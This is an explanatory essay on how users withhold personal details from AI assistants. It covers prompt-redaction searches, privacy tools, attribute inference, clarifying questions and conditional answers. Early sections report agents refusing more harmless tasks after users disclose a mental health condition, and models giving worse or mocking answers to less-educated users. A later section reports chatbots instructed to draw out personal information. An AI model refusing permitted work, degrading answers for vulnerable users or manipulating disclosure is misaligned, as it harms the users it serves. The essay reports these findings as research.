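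### When disclosure makes the answer worse

Some assistants already refuse more often when users reveal something sensitive. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents harmless multi-step tasks under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a short bio about an office job and hobbies, and with the same bio plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

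| Share of harmless tasks refused | No bio | Bio | Bio with mental health condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus and Haiku, the ordinary bio raised refusals more than the mental health sentence did, so stigma can't be the only cause. The tasks were also harmless versions of malicious ones, which may have made refusals more likely. Across models and tasks, the extra effect of the sentence was modest and not always statistically significant. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. Still, an assistant that remembers a user's old conversation about depression could become more likely to refuse unrelated requests, and the user would have no way of knowing why.

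Earlier models gave worse answers to people who seemed less educated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting short user bios in front of multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on the misconception questions when the bio suggested that the user had little schooling or spoke English as a second language. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no bio, and sometimes mocked their English. The bios were exaggerated, and newer models have replaced all three. None of the questions depended on who was asking, so the personal details could only make the answers worse.

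Newer models can respond kindly and still misread the person. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, took real posts by people in distress and added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White." Across six models, the added identity made little difference to whether the model refused, recognized a risk of suicide or gave details of a crisis service. But some models attributed the distress to the identity. In response to a post about surgery, rent and a relationship, one model mentioned "financial worries" when the post began by saying the writer was White. It replaced this with "your immigration status" when the writer was said to be an immigrant, although the post never connected the distress to immigration.

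Overall, models did not often blame a marginalized identity that a user had disclosed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the two models most prone to it, did so in 4.6% of answers on one set of posts and 8.7% on another. For immigrants, the figures were 14% and 34%. Blaming the identity may sometimes be right, and disclosure also had benefits. When people said they were gay, lesbian, bisexual or trans, 15 to 28% of answers named a service for them, compared with less than 3% for immigrants. Instructions written with a clinician cut the blaming to under 1%, but also made the models engage less with identity in general.

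Withholding personal details doesn't fully protect people from such guesses. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), the most striking case of needless focus on identity was a reply to a woman who had disclosed only her gender. The paper found no refusals in 450 answers to mental health questions, whether or not the user had stated a sexual orientation.

A promise of confidentiality won't reassure a user who withholds facts because she expects the assistant itself to refuse or stereotype her. She can often avoid the problem by stating a constraint without the identity behind it. In Kempermann's study, neither professionals nor users put ethnicity or religion among the five most important facts for any theme. Mental illness is harder to leave out. Professionals ranked health first for questions about stress and diet, so a user who hides her condition to avoid a refusal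 may be withholding what the advice most depends on.

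## How much personal detail a prompt can lose: a search for the minimum

Many prompts contain personal details that don't affect the answer. Someone who wants help with the tone of a cover letter can replace her name and address with invented ones and get equally good suggestions. *Data minimization*, a principle in European data protection law, holds that people and organizations should share or collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, applied it to chatbots by measuring how many details a prompt can lose before the answer gets worse. Their results are the strongest evidence that privacy and a good answer often don't conflict, but the results cover only details that users had already typed.

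### From a principle to a formula

A model first picks out the personal details in a prompt, such as names, places, dates, employers and illnesses. The method then does one of three things with each detail. It can retain it, abstract it, or redact it, leaving a placeholder that shows only what type of detail was there. If *x* is the prompt and *a* is the list of choices, one for each detail, then τ(*x*; *a*) is the edited prompt. The aim is to

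maximize Priv(τ(*x*; *a*)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(*x*; *a*)))) ≥ γ

Here F is the model that answers the prompt, and R puts the real details back into its answer wherever a placeholder or general phrase appears. Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality. The goal is to find the most private prompt whose answer meets this minimum, and extra privacy can't make up for an answer that falls below it.

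The experiments measured quality as pass or fail. For ordinary chats, GPT-4o compared the answer to the edited prompt with the answer to the original, and passed the new answer if it covered every key point the user had raised. For exam questions, the model had to choose the right option five times out of five.

Privacy is harder to score, because people differ over what they mind revealing. Zhou and colleagues asked at least five people which prompt was more private in each of 150 pairs of edited prompts. They then trained a small model to make the same comparison. It matched the human verdict on 71% of pairs, and on 89% of those where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed, which were fewer than half of the pairs.

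### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a woman types, "I'm Priya, I live in Leeds and I bank with Barclays. My job ends soon. Should I lock my savings into a five-year account?" The program finds her name, her city and her bank. With three options for each, the prompt has 27 possible versions.

The first stage tests each detail separately, leaving the other two unchanged. Redacting the name makes no difference. Redacting "Leeds" does no harm because "Barclays" still suggests that Priya is in Britain, and redacting "Barclays" is harmless because "Leeds" suggests the same. If redacting and abstracting a detail both spoil the answer, the program *freezes* that detail and keeps it in every later version. It would have frozen "Leeds" if Priya had asked for her nearest branch.

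The second stage starts with the most private version that the first stage allows. If the answer fails, the program creates new versions, each with one detail loosened by one step, either from a placeholder to a general phrase or from a general phrase to the real detail. It then tries the untried version that the small model ranks as most private.

| Try | Name | City | Bank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
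| 1 | Placeholder | Placeholder | Placeholder | Fails, because the model assumes she is American and describes the wrong deposit insurance |
| 2 | "a woman" | Placeholder | Placeholder | Fails for the same reason |
| 3 | Placeholder | Placeholder | "a British bank" | Passes, and the search stops |

Testing the details one at a time would have missed this, because the prompt can lose the city or the bank, but not both. If every version had failed, the program would have returned the original prompt. The sentence about her job stayed in because the program did not count it as a personal detail. If it had, the search would still have needed to keep that fact in some form, since the advice depends on it.

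The search doesn't protect anyone by itself because the model must first answer the original prompt, with every detail included, to provide a basis for comparison. Zhou and colleagues use the search as a benchmark for faster methods that could run on the user's own device and edit the prompt before sending it.

### What real chats could lose

The researchers ran the search on 315 messages with a clear task and at least three personal details, drawn from two public collections of real conversations, ShareGPT and WildChat. They also used 218 medical and legal exam questions. The figures below are shares of the details found. The number at the end of some models' names is their size in billions of parameters.

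| Model | Chats: redacted | Chats: abstracted | Chats: kept | Exam questions: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.5% | 10.6% | 11.9% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
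| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 56.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models need less personal information. The results at the extremes fit that conclusion, but those in the middle are less consistent. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, could do without more of the details than Claude Sonnet 4 could, and Exaone needed more of them than a Qwen model less than a quarter of its size. The smallest model may have needed fewer than the measured 69.7% of details. A weak model's answers can change whenever the wording does, and a placeholder may confuse it, so a failed test doesn't prove that the missing detail mattered.

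Names, organizations, places and dates made up four-fifths of the 2,009 details in the chats. Health, money and marital status accounted for only about 5%. The headline figure for GPT-5 therefore mostly reflects identifiers, and is much weaker evidence about the circumstances people ask for advice on. In the ShareGPT messages, GPT-5 could do without 93.6% of names but only 68.8% of places. Places and dates accounted for 74 of the 85 details that had to stay, presumably because they more often affect the task, as when someone is planning a trip.

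The search may also have removed slightly too much, because it stops at the first version that passes and GPT-4o judged each chat answer only once. If GPT-4o wrongly passed 5% of bad answers, a search that tried 20 bad versions would have a 64% chance of accepting one. Mistakes in the first stage lead the search to remove too little, because two wrongly failed tests are enough to freeze a detail that could have been removed.

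### Diagnosing a patient without the symptoms

The exam results look even better for privacy, but the medical ones are hard to take at face value. The 108 medical questions contained 976 details, of which 743 were health information. GPT-5 still chose the right answer five times out of five with 95.4% of that health information redacted, along with every patient's age and sex. Taken literally, this means GPT-5 can diagnose patients with almost no information about their condition.

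There are more ordinary explanations. Zhou and colleagues say the models may have seen these questions during training. The answer options also contain hints that a real patient can't offer. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the smallest, had answered correctly five times in a row, which would have left mostly easy ones. In the British trial, by contrast, GPT-4o's advice seems to have changed because one participant didn't mention that a headache had come on suddenly.

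The legal result is more believable. GPT-5 could do without 98.8% of the 402 details in the 110 legal questions, and 392 of those details were names, organizations, places or dates, which lawyers can often remove from a case without changing the legal point.

### Choosing in advance

The researchers also asked each model to choose which details to retain, abstract or redact without first testing any options. On the ShareGPT messages, GPT-5 chose to redact only 13.8% of the details, whereas the search had found it could do without 82.9%. It chose to abstract more often, and the two actions together covered 69.5% of the details, compared with 92.9% in the search. GPT-4.1 abstracted almost everything, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 63.1% of the details unchanged. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models "may lack awareness of what information they actually need".

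Some of this gap arises because the search can check whether the answer survived, while a model that chooses in advance has to allow for the chance that a detail will matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 97.0% of the health information in the medical questions, although the search showed that 70.0% could be removed. A careful doctor would also have kept the symptoms. GPT-5's choice to keep 8 of 20 web addresses in the ShareGPT messages is harder to justify, since the search could redact all of them.

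Users who edit their own prompts have to make the same prediction, usually knowing less about the subject than the model does. Someone who asks about debt may delete any mention of her illness because it seems private and irrelevant, but the professionals in Kempermann's study ranked health among the five facts that mattered most.

### The fact she never typed

Now suppose that Priya had left out the sentence about her job. The model would recommend the five-year account, and the search would test whether it still did so without her name, city and bank. If the recommendation stayed the same, the search would correctly show that removing those details had not made the advice worse. But the advice would already have been bad, because she had left out her job before the search began.

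The method compares one answer with another but doesn't check whether either is right for the person. Kempermann and colleagues judged advice against a client's profile and found it safer for vulnerable clients when the prompt included more facts about them. The two results are compatible because a client can hide her name and employer without making the advice much worse, but can be harmed if she hides an eating disorder.

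Redaction also removes less information than leaving a detail out. The model can tell from a placeholder for health information that the user mentioned some health problem, so it can ask about it or answer more cautiously. If she leaves out her illness, the model gets no such signal. The program also puts the real names and dates back into the finished answer, while a user who edits her prompt by hand has to do that herself.

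A fairer test of withholding would start with prompts in which people describe their whole situation, including what they would normally hide. Researchers could then remove facts one at a time and have experts judge how well each answer suited the person. The search could stay the same, with the experts' judgments replacing GPT-4o's.

### Tools that edit the prompt

Zhou and Li had earlier helped build a Chrome extension, described in *Rescriber* (2024), that highlights personal details in ChatGPT's text box and lets users choose which to redact or abstract. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reports that, in tests, people tended to abstract details when the chatbot needed the context and redact them when it didn't. That is roughly what data minimization recommends, and if the search results hold, these changes should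 rarely harm the answer when the detail is a name.

*Casper* (2024) presents a browser extension that leaves less to the user. It filters prompts in three layers inside the browser, without a cloud service. It automatically replaces identifying details with placeholders and warns the user about sensitive topics. The placeholders should do little harm, but the warnings could do more. If the whole question is about an abortion or a debt, a placeholder doesn't help, so a user who takes the warning seriously may have to drop the question.

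*CLEAR* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) informs users about privacy risks and leaves the wording of prompts to them. The tool, designed after five workshops with users, detects sensitive information, summarizes the relevant parts of the privacy policy and describes what could go wrong. Users found it easy to use and understood the risks better afterward. It can affect the AI's answers only through what people decide to type, and correcting their mistaken beliefs about data deletion or training could lead them to share either more or less.

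### Ten students and a warning panel

Nezhad and colleagues watched such decisions as people made them. They gave ten computer science students a copy of ChatGPT's interface and office-style tasks, such as summarizing emails and searching a housing contract. The materials contained invented personal details, and the researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In a second session, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a message that contained names, addresses, dates of birth or similar identifiers. The student could use it to redact each item, replace it with a fake or make it more general.

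Without the panel, eight of the ten students gave no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the details. One cut some details early on but later stopped, and another hardly used the chatbot. With the panel, three students anonymized everything it flagged and five anonymized some of it. Four also began removing details by hand before sending messages. Every student worked without the panel first, so practice may explain part of the change, but judging by the students' comments, the panel was probably the main cause.

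Most of the students weighed privacy against the quality of the answer. One student made addresses more general instead of redacting them, so that the chatbot could still estimate travel times. Another kept the names in a contract because the chatbot had to tell two people apart. The same student was relieved that redacting details from another document did not seem to have affected the answer. The researchers did not score the answers, so nobody knows how often such judgments were right.

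The panel prompted some students to hide details they had been willing to share. One normally didn't mind sharing names but redacted them because the panel made it easy. Another was surprised to see addresses and dates of birth on the list, then concluded that they must be important. This withholding was needless in that the students had no worry of their own, but it was probably harmless in these tasks because most of the details were irrelevant.

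A similar panel could do more damage in a conversation about health or money. The researchers deliberately left health and financial details out of what the panel detected, to see whether students would protect them unprompted, and only one did. If a tool flagged those details too, it would put warnings on facts the advice depends on. Like the elaborate confidentiality assurances in survey research, a red highlight on the word "diabetes" could make people more wary. A warning would be safer if it came with a note that the detail might affect the answer, or with a phrase that was vaguer but still useful. For dates of birth, the students' panel suggested a general version that kept the year.

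Privacy settings could also lead people to withhold less. After one student opted out of training and switched off the chatbot's memory, he stopped anonymizing altogether, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. He is only one person, but his case fits Brandimarte's finding that people disclose more when they feel in control.

### What the remaining words give away

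A user can remove every name from a prompt and still reveal who she is through what remains. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice such clues in *Beyond PII*. They showed 240 Americans short, artificial online comments, each containing clues that let a language model infer one fact about the writer, such as age, occupation or birthplace. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight facts. They identified the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and worst on occupation, which they identified 21% of the time.

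The researchers then revealed the fact and asked people to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it.

| Who or what rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Participants | 27.6% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, with general phrases | 12.0% |

*Rescriber* is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed to remove details that people state outright. Its figures also cover only the 78% of comments in which it found anything to remove. ChatGPT did best, but using it to disguise a text requires giving it the original.

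Many rewrites failed because they left the clue in place. In one comment, a taxi driver wrote that people respected him for driving them around. A participant changed this to giving them rides, which still pointed to the job. Another comment mentioned an MBA, and replacing that with "my degree" hid the qualification. In a sample of 124 rewrites, abstraction worked in 67% of cases and paraphrasing in 37%. Wang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of successes and failures in that sample, so the rates are useful for comparing strategies but too high as estimates of how often each one works.

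These results seem to contradict a test by Zhou and colleagues, but the two tests measured different things. In Zhou's test, two other language models tried to guess the details that the search had hidden. They recovered at most 7.7% of redacted details and 14.9% of abstracted ones in any of the four sets of prompts. Those details had appeared in the prompt in plain words, and the models had to name each one exactly. Wang's comments never stated the fact outright, and the researchers chose them because they contained clues to it. Removing explicit details seems to protect those details fairly well, but does much less to hide what the rest of the text implies. Newer models are probably better at guessing than any in these two studies.

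A user can therefore get worse advice and still reveal what she meant to hide. If a nurse leaves out her occupation, the advice may ignore it, even though her questions about night shifts and drug charts make it obvious. To disguise these clues too, she would have to blur or falsify more of what she writes. Misdirection, or adding false or irrelevant information, blocked the inference in 58% of the sampled rewrites that used it, but a false detail in a request for advice could also mislead the assistant.

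### One tool for every kind of chat

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argued in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that the field is looking for something that cannot exist. By "context" they mean the setting in which information flows, as in Nissenbaum's theory, rather than the facts of a user's case. They reviewed 31 papers on protecting prompts and found that over three-quarters proposed methods for every use of a chatbot, while more than half did not discuss their limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they found were for general use. Nearly half of these tools ran a model locally, and the rest removed details from prompts or used protected hardware.

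They argue that no single tool can protect privacy strongly, give good answers, cost little, be easy to use and suit every setting. One of their invented users, Avery, wants a marathon plan but worries about targeted advertising. Another, Tao, wants quick help with casual emails. Removing names works well enough for Tao but does little for Avery, because an advertiser can profit from the training and diet details that the plan depends on.

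Ganesh and colleagues are also skeptical of methods that add random noise to prompts. These methods are based on *differential privacy*, which makes it hard to tell which of several similar prompts a person wrote. One might replace the name of a drug with that of a similar one, but anyone reading the prompt could still guess the illness. As with Warner's pointer, the noise hides the fact that the assistant needs, so the user might get an answer about the wrong drug.

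The criticism also applies to the search for the minimum. Its measure of privacy ranks prompts by how sensitive people in general find them, without accounting for whom a particular user fears. A user who fears her employer may care most about hiding the company's name, while one who fears her husband may not mind revealing it but need to hide a plan to move out. The raters often disagreed, which suggests that no single ranking would suit both users.

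One objection is that an imperfect general tool is better than none, since few people will choose a different tool for each kind of question. Ganesh and colleagues accept that a basic tool can be useful, but argue that it can leave people worse off if feeling safe leads them to share more. They don't test this experimentally. The student who stopped anonymizing after changing two settings shows that it can happen, but others responded to the panel by starting to remove details by hand.

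## Assistants that ask for missing facts or answer for several cases

A tool that edits prompts can only work with what the user has typed. When a decisive fact is missing, the assistant has to ask for it, guess it, or write an answer that holds either way. Three studies from 2026 measured how well models detect and fill such gaps, but all three assumed that users had no reason to withhold information.

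### Research agents rarely ask

A *deep research agent* is an AI system that runs many searches and then writes a long report, usually with citations. To learn what people leave out when they use one, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had three junior researchers revise their questions to an agent until they were satisfied with the answer (*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*). In 176 cases, the final question included something missing from the first, most often the scope, such as a place, a period or a group of people (45%), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

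The researchers then removed this kind of information from questions in three benchmarks and gave the questions to three agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each report answered the complete question. The table shows the results when they removed all the information at once. "Unaware" means the agent gave no sign of noticing a gap, "assumed" means it stated an assumption and carried on, and "asked" means it asked the user a question instead of answering.

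| Benchmark | Agent | Fall in score | Unaware | Assumed | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 62.8% | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 64.8% | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 60.2% | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| ScholarQA | DR Tulu | 35.5% | 86.1% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| ScholarQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 25.8% | 73.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| ScholarQA | Tongyi | 52.8% | 84.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
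| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 43.6% | 48.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 45.4% | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 40.0% | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

These are severe cases, because the researchers had a model rewrite the questions to remove all the important details. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms hurt results less, and removing preferences often made no detectable difference. The scores may also slightly understate GPT-5.4's performance, since the agent lost points for asking if a run that ended in a question was marked like a finished report.

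Reports still lost quality when the agent stated its assumptions. In three of four comparisons, they lost more than reports in which the agent didn't notice that anything was missing, perhaps because agents state assumptions when a question is especially vague.

The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so checking them would not expose the problem. One question was about an inhaled drug that slows bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A patient who kept her operation private could get a well-sourced report on a problem she doesn't have.

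### What to ask, and when to stop

Huang and colleagues found that models underestimate how much is missing. They also tested which facts the models would ask for. Their 5,251 problems cover mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, and for most of them the researchers know the smallest set of facts that settles the answer. When models had to name that set in logic puzzles, no model was right more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

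A poor first question did little harm when models could ask questions one at a time. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question and a good second one ended with enough information almost as often as those that started well. Models more often failed because they stopped asking too soon. In the medical problems, models that asked questions out of order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is recent or long-standing determines which examination comes next.

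Huang's models almost never mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one, whereas Wen's agents mostly gave no sign of noticing that facts were missing. This is likely because Huang and colleagues asked directly how many facts were missing, while Wen's agents had to bring it up unprompted. Models can probably detect many missing facts that they don't mention by default.

The test treats every question as equally burdensome. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real questions differ in effort, invasiveness and risk, but their test does not reward models for choosing a bland question over an intrusive one.

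### How training puts a value on a question

An assistant can't use the formula from the savings question to calculate the value of asking, because it doesn't know what the user has left out. Pranav M R and colleagues avoided this problem by training on requests from which they had removed the details themselves.

They started with long descriptions of photographs and used a model to break each one into separate details, with a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?" They hid between one and 15 details and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. A simulated user who knew the full description answered them. The assistant then wrote its own description, and a judge model checked which hidden details it contained. The reward was

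recovered share = hidden details found in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The assistant tried each request 32 times, and the training compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that four details are hidden and the average attempt recovers two, for a reward of 0.5. If an attempt recovers three, it earns 0.75, and the training makes its questions more likely; if it recovers only one, the training makes them less likely. Details that the assistant can guess without asking raise the reward of every attempt about equally, so they have little effect on the comparison.

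The method therefore scores whole conversations rather than single questions. This is consistent with the formula because the gains from each question sum to the total gain. If the expected share rises from 0.15 to 0.40 after one answer and to 0.55 after another, the questions contributed 0.25 and 0.15, which add up to the total improvement of 0.40.

With patient simulated users, the assistant recovered 27.7% of hidden details before training and 78.2% after. The trained assistant recovered only 13.6% without asking any questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions. When it could decide how many questions to ask, it stopped too early and recovered less, much as Huang's models did.

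Pranav M R and colleagues also had 76 people describe photographs to the assistant and answer its questions for as long as they liked. Participants answered 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the images produced with the trained assistant were slightly closer to the originals. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, but each round still took less time on average.

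Nobody has a reason to hide what is in a stranger's photograph. Some of the simulated users do give up, but they become more likely to quit with each question, whatever its subject. A user worried about privacy may answer ten questions about her savings goals and leave at the first one about her employer. An assistant trained on these simulated users would not learn which questions make her leave.

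### The chance of a truthful answer

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) includes among its conditions for asking that the user would be able to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers programming tasks, gives an example of a question that most users couldn't answer: what is the internal state of the cache manager? But a user who can answer may still not want to. As a rough rule,

value of asking = value of a truthful answer × chance of getting one

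In the savings example, where one user in ten is about to lose her job, a truthful answer adds 6 units to the average user's benefit. If only half of users answer, asking adds an average of 3 units. If the annoyance of being asked reduces each user's benefit by 1 unit, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a truthful answer exceeds one in six.

However, the average chance of a true answer can be misleading, because the whole gain of 6 comes from people who are about to lose their jobs. Everyone else gets the same advice either way. Suppose that all 900 users with safe jobs say so, but only 30 of the 100 who are losing theirs admit it, and the other 70 claim that their jobs are safe. Then 93% of answers are true, and multiplying 6 by 93% gives an expected gain of about 5.6. The actual gain is 30 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 1.8, because only 30% of the people who needed different advice told the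 truth.

The assistant could instead ask whether the user might need the money early. Suppose 90 of the 100 people losing their jobs say yes, which saves them 5,400 in total. If 90 cautious people with safe jobs also say yes, they give up 900 by keeping cash. The net gain is 4.5 per user. If everyone answered honestly, this question would gain only 5.1 per user, compared with 6 for asking about the job. But it does better here because more of the people at risk are willing to answer it.

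### Questions that get too much

People may also tell an assistant more than they should. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots. Some were ordinary, and the others had instructions to collect personal information. More than 90% of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed some, but only 24% of people given an optional form before a chat disclosed anything on it.

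The chatbots that asked most openly collected the most information, but people also gave them more false information. The researchers could confirm false details from 40 participants, 33 of whom had talked to those chatbots. Chatbots with a sympathetic manner collected less, but people trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones and were no more likely to report lying to them. A warm manner seems to have made people more honest but not more talkative. That would help a dishonest assistant as much as one that needs a true answer.

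Participants mostly revealed fairly ordinary facts, such as their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health or income. They could also talk about anything they liked, so many of the questions had no bearing on what they wanted. By contrast, at least one possible answer to a genuine clarifying question would change the advice, but users often can't tell whether a question is of this kind.

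Pranav M R and colleagues reward their assistant for each hidden detail it recovers, which is reasonable for pictures. If a developer used the same reward for personal advice, the assistant would learn to draw out as many facts as it could, including those the user had left out on purpose. A safer reward would count only improvements in the advice and subtract something for each sensitive fact the assistant requests.

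Some methods target deliberate withholding. *RPS* (2026) describes a questioning strategy for facts that clients may hold back because they are sensitive or unfavorable. The strategy points out gaps in the client's story. This could help a lawyer prepare a case, since an opponent may find the gaps anyway. In a general chatbot, it would press people to disclose information they had a right to withhold.

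Even harmless questions can make people check an assistant's advice less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 180 people in which an assistant gave advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, either at once or after asking two questions about the user's preferences. People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent about a quarter less time reviewing the advice. They accepted 52% of answers that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% in the other group. They were also more likely to accept correct answers, so their extra trust was partly deserved. But they accepted mistakes more often on a topic the assistant had just asked about (60%) than on one it hadn't (43%). If a user gives a half-true answer about her job, the advice is most likely to be wrong where it depends on that answer,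 and she may check that part least.

### Asking for less

An assistant can explain why it is asking for a fact: "A five-year account is a poor choice if you may need the money sooner. Is that likely?" The explanation helps users who don't see why a fact, such as their job, is relevant. It also lets users who don't want to reply work out the advice themselves. Zhan's participants found the most open requests less relevant and less justified, and lied more in response to them. This fits the idea that giving reasons encourages honesty, but the researchers didn't test explanations separately. A long explanation might alarm people, as elaborate confidentiality assurances did in surveys.

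A range reveals less than an exact figure. When people can't or won't give an exact amount, survey interviewers can ask whether it is above or below some value and then narrow it down. According to *Unfolding brackets for reducing item nonresponse in economic surveys* (1995), national surveys often lacked 20 to 25% of their financial data, and this method could cut the share of completely missing data by two-thirds. Later evidence suggests that it works mainly for people who don't know the exact figure and does little for those who don't want to give it. An assistant should set the cutoffs where its advice would change. For example, it may be enough to ask "Could you cover six months of bills without this money?" instead of asking for a salary or a bank balance.

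"Prefer not to say" gives people an alternative to lying. *Measuring self-disclosure online* (Joinson, Paine and colleagues, 2008) found that people's use of this option changed when researchers varied the level of privacy, so it can serve as a measure of privacy-driven withholding. An earlier paper, *Personalization, authentication and self-disclosure in self-administered Internet surveys* (Joinson, Woodley and Reips, 2004), found in an experiment that a personalized greeting tended to make people choose "I prefer not to answer" more often when asked about their salary. An assistant that greets users by name might also make them more guarded.

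In the savings example, suppose the 70 people who lied about their jobs decline to answer instead, along with 90 people whose jobs are safe. About 44% of those who decline are then losing their jobs, so the assistant should advise them to keep cash. Asking about the job now adds 5.1 per user instead of 1.8, but this gain depends on the assistant treating a refusal as a warning. Warner, Kitkowska and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating 'Prefer not to say' Around Sensitive Disclosures*, question how voluntary "prefer not to say" fields are.

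An assistant also needs to distinguish users who don't know the answer from those who don't want to give it. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots that conduct interviews, includes a classifier that separates people who have no relevant experience from those who decline to answer, for instance because the information is confidential. Someone who doesn't know how secure her job is may welcome help judging it, but someone who would rather not say needs advice that doesn't depend on her answer.

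### Answering for both cases

A *conditional answer* gives advice for each possible case and lets the user pick the one that applies. For the savings question, it could read: "If there is a real chance you'll lose your income or need this money within five years, keep it in cash. If your income is secure and you have other savings, the five-year account pays more." The woman whose job is ending reads the first sentence and keeps her money accessible, without telling the company anything about her job.

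Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to write replies that answer several readings of a request. If a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model gives one answer that applies the budget limit to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for covering every valid reading of an ambiguous request and penalized it for adding readings to a clear one. It covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with. The ambiguity in their cases comes from wording rather than missing facts about the user's life, but the replies take the same form.

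If every user follows the right branch, the average benefit is 9, the same as if everyone had disclosed. Some users will choose the wrong branch, and if their share is *e*, the average is 9 − 15*e*. That is 7.5 at a 10% error rate, and it stays above the 3 from unconditional advice until errors reach 40%. In the British medical trial, people chose among a chatbot's suggested conditions barely better than at random, so errors could be common. However, users should find it easier to judge whether their own job is at risk than to choose between diagnoses.

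| Approach | Average benefit | What the chat shows about a user losing her job |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the usual case | 3.0 | Nothing |
| Ask about her job; 70 of 100 lie | 4.8 | The job loss or a false statement |
| Ask about her job; those 70 decline instead | 8.1 | The job loss or a refusal |
| Ask whether she may need the money early | 7.5 | Usually, that she may need it |
| Conditional answer; one in ten chooses wrongly | 7.5 | Nothing |
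| Everyone tells the truth | 9.0 | The job loss |

The ranking depends on invented rates, but of the approaches here, only the conditional answer improves on the default without asking her to reveal anything. Her reply can still reveal which case applies to her, for example if she asks, "How do I find a good cash account?" A careful assistant would therefore include the next steps for both cases in its answer.

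Conditional answers become unwieldy as the number of facts grows, because *k* yes-or-no facts can create up to 2^*k* cases. Three facts can require eight branches, and the 14 facts in Kempermann's client profiles could require 16,384 if each were a yes or no. Saparina and Lapata stop at five readings and suggest that clarifying questions may work better beyond that.

People seem to make a similar choice. For *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people how a bartender should respond to "What drinks do you have?" When the customer's taste was uncertain, people tended to list everything if there were few drinks and to ask what the customer wanted if there were many. In another experiment, people were somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would be costly, such as breaking down the wrong door. The paper's model makes asking more likely as *expected regret*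 rises, which is the value of asking when the answer is certain to be truthful. A guarded user would again make asking less valuable.

Many combinations of facts lead to the same advice, so the assistant has fewer cases to cover. Suppose the savings advice depends on whether she has expensive debt, whether her income may stop, and whether she has other savings. Of the eight combinations, the four with debt all lead to "pay off the debt first", three lead to "keep cash", and one leads to the five-year account. The assistant can write this as a short checklist for her to read in order. A checklist works less well when facts interact, as when a drug's dose depends jointly on age, kidney function and other medicines.

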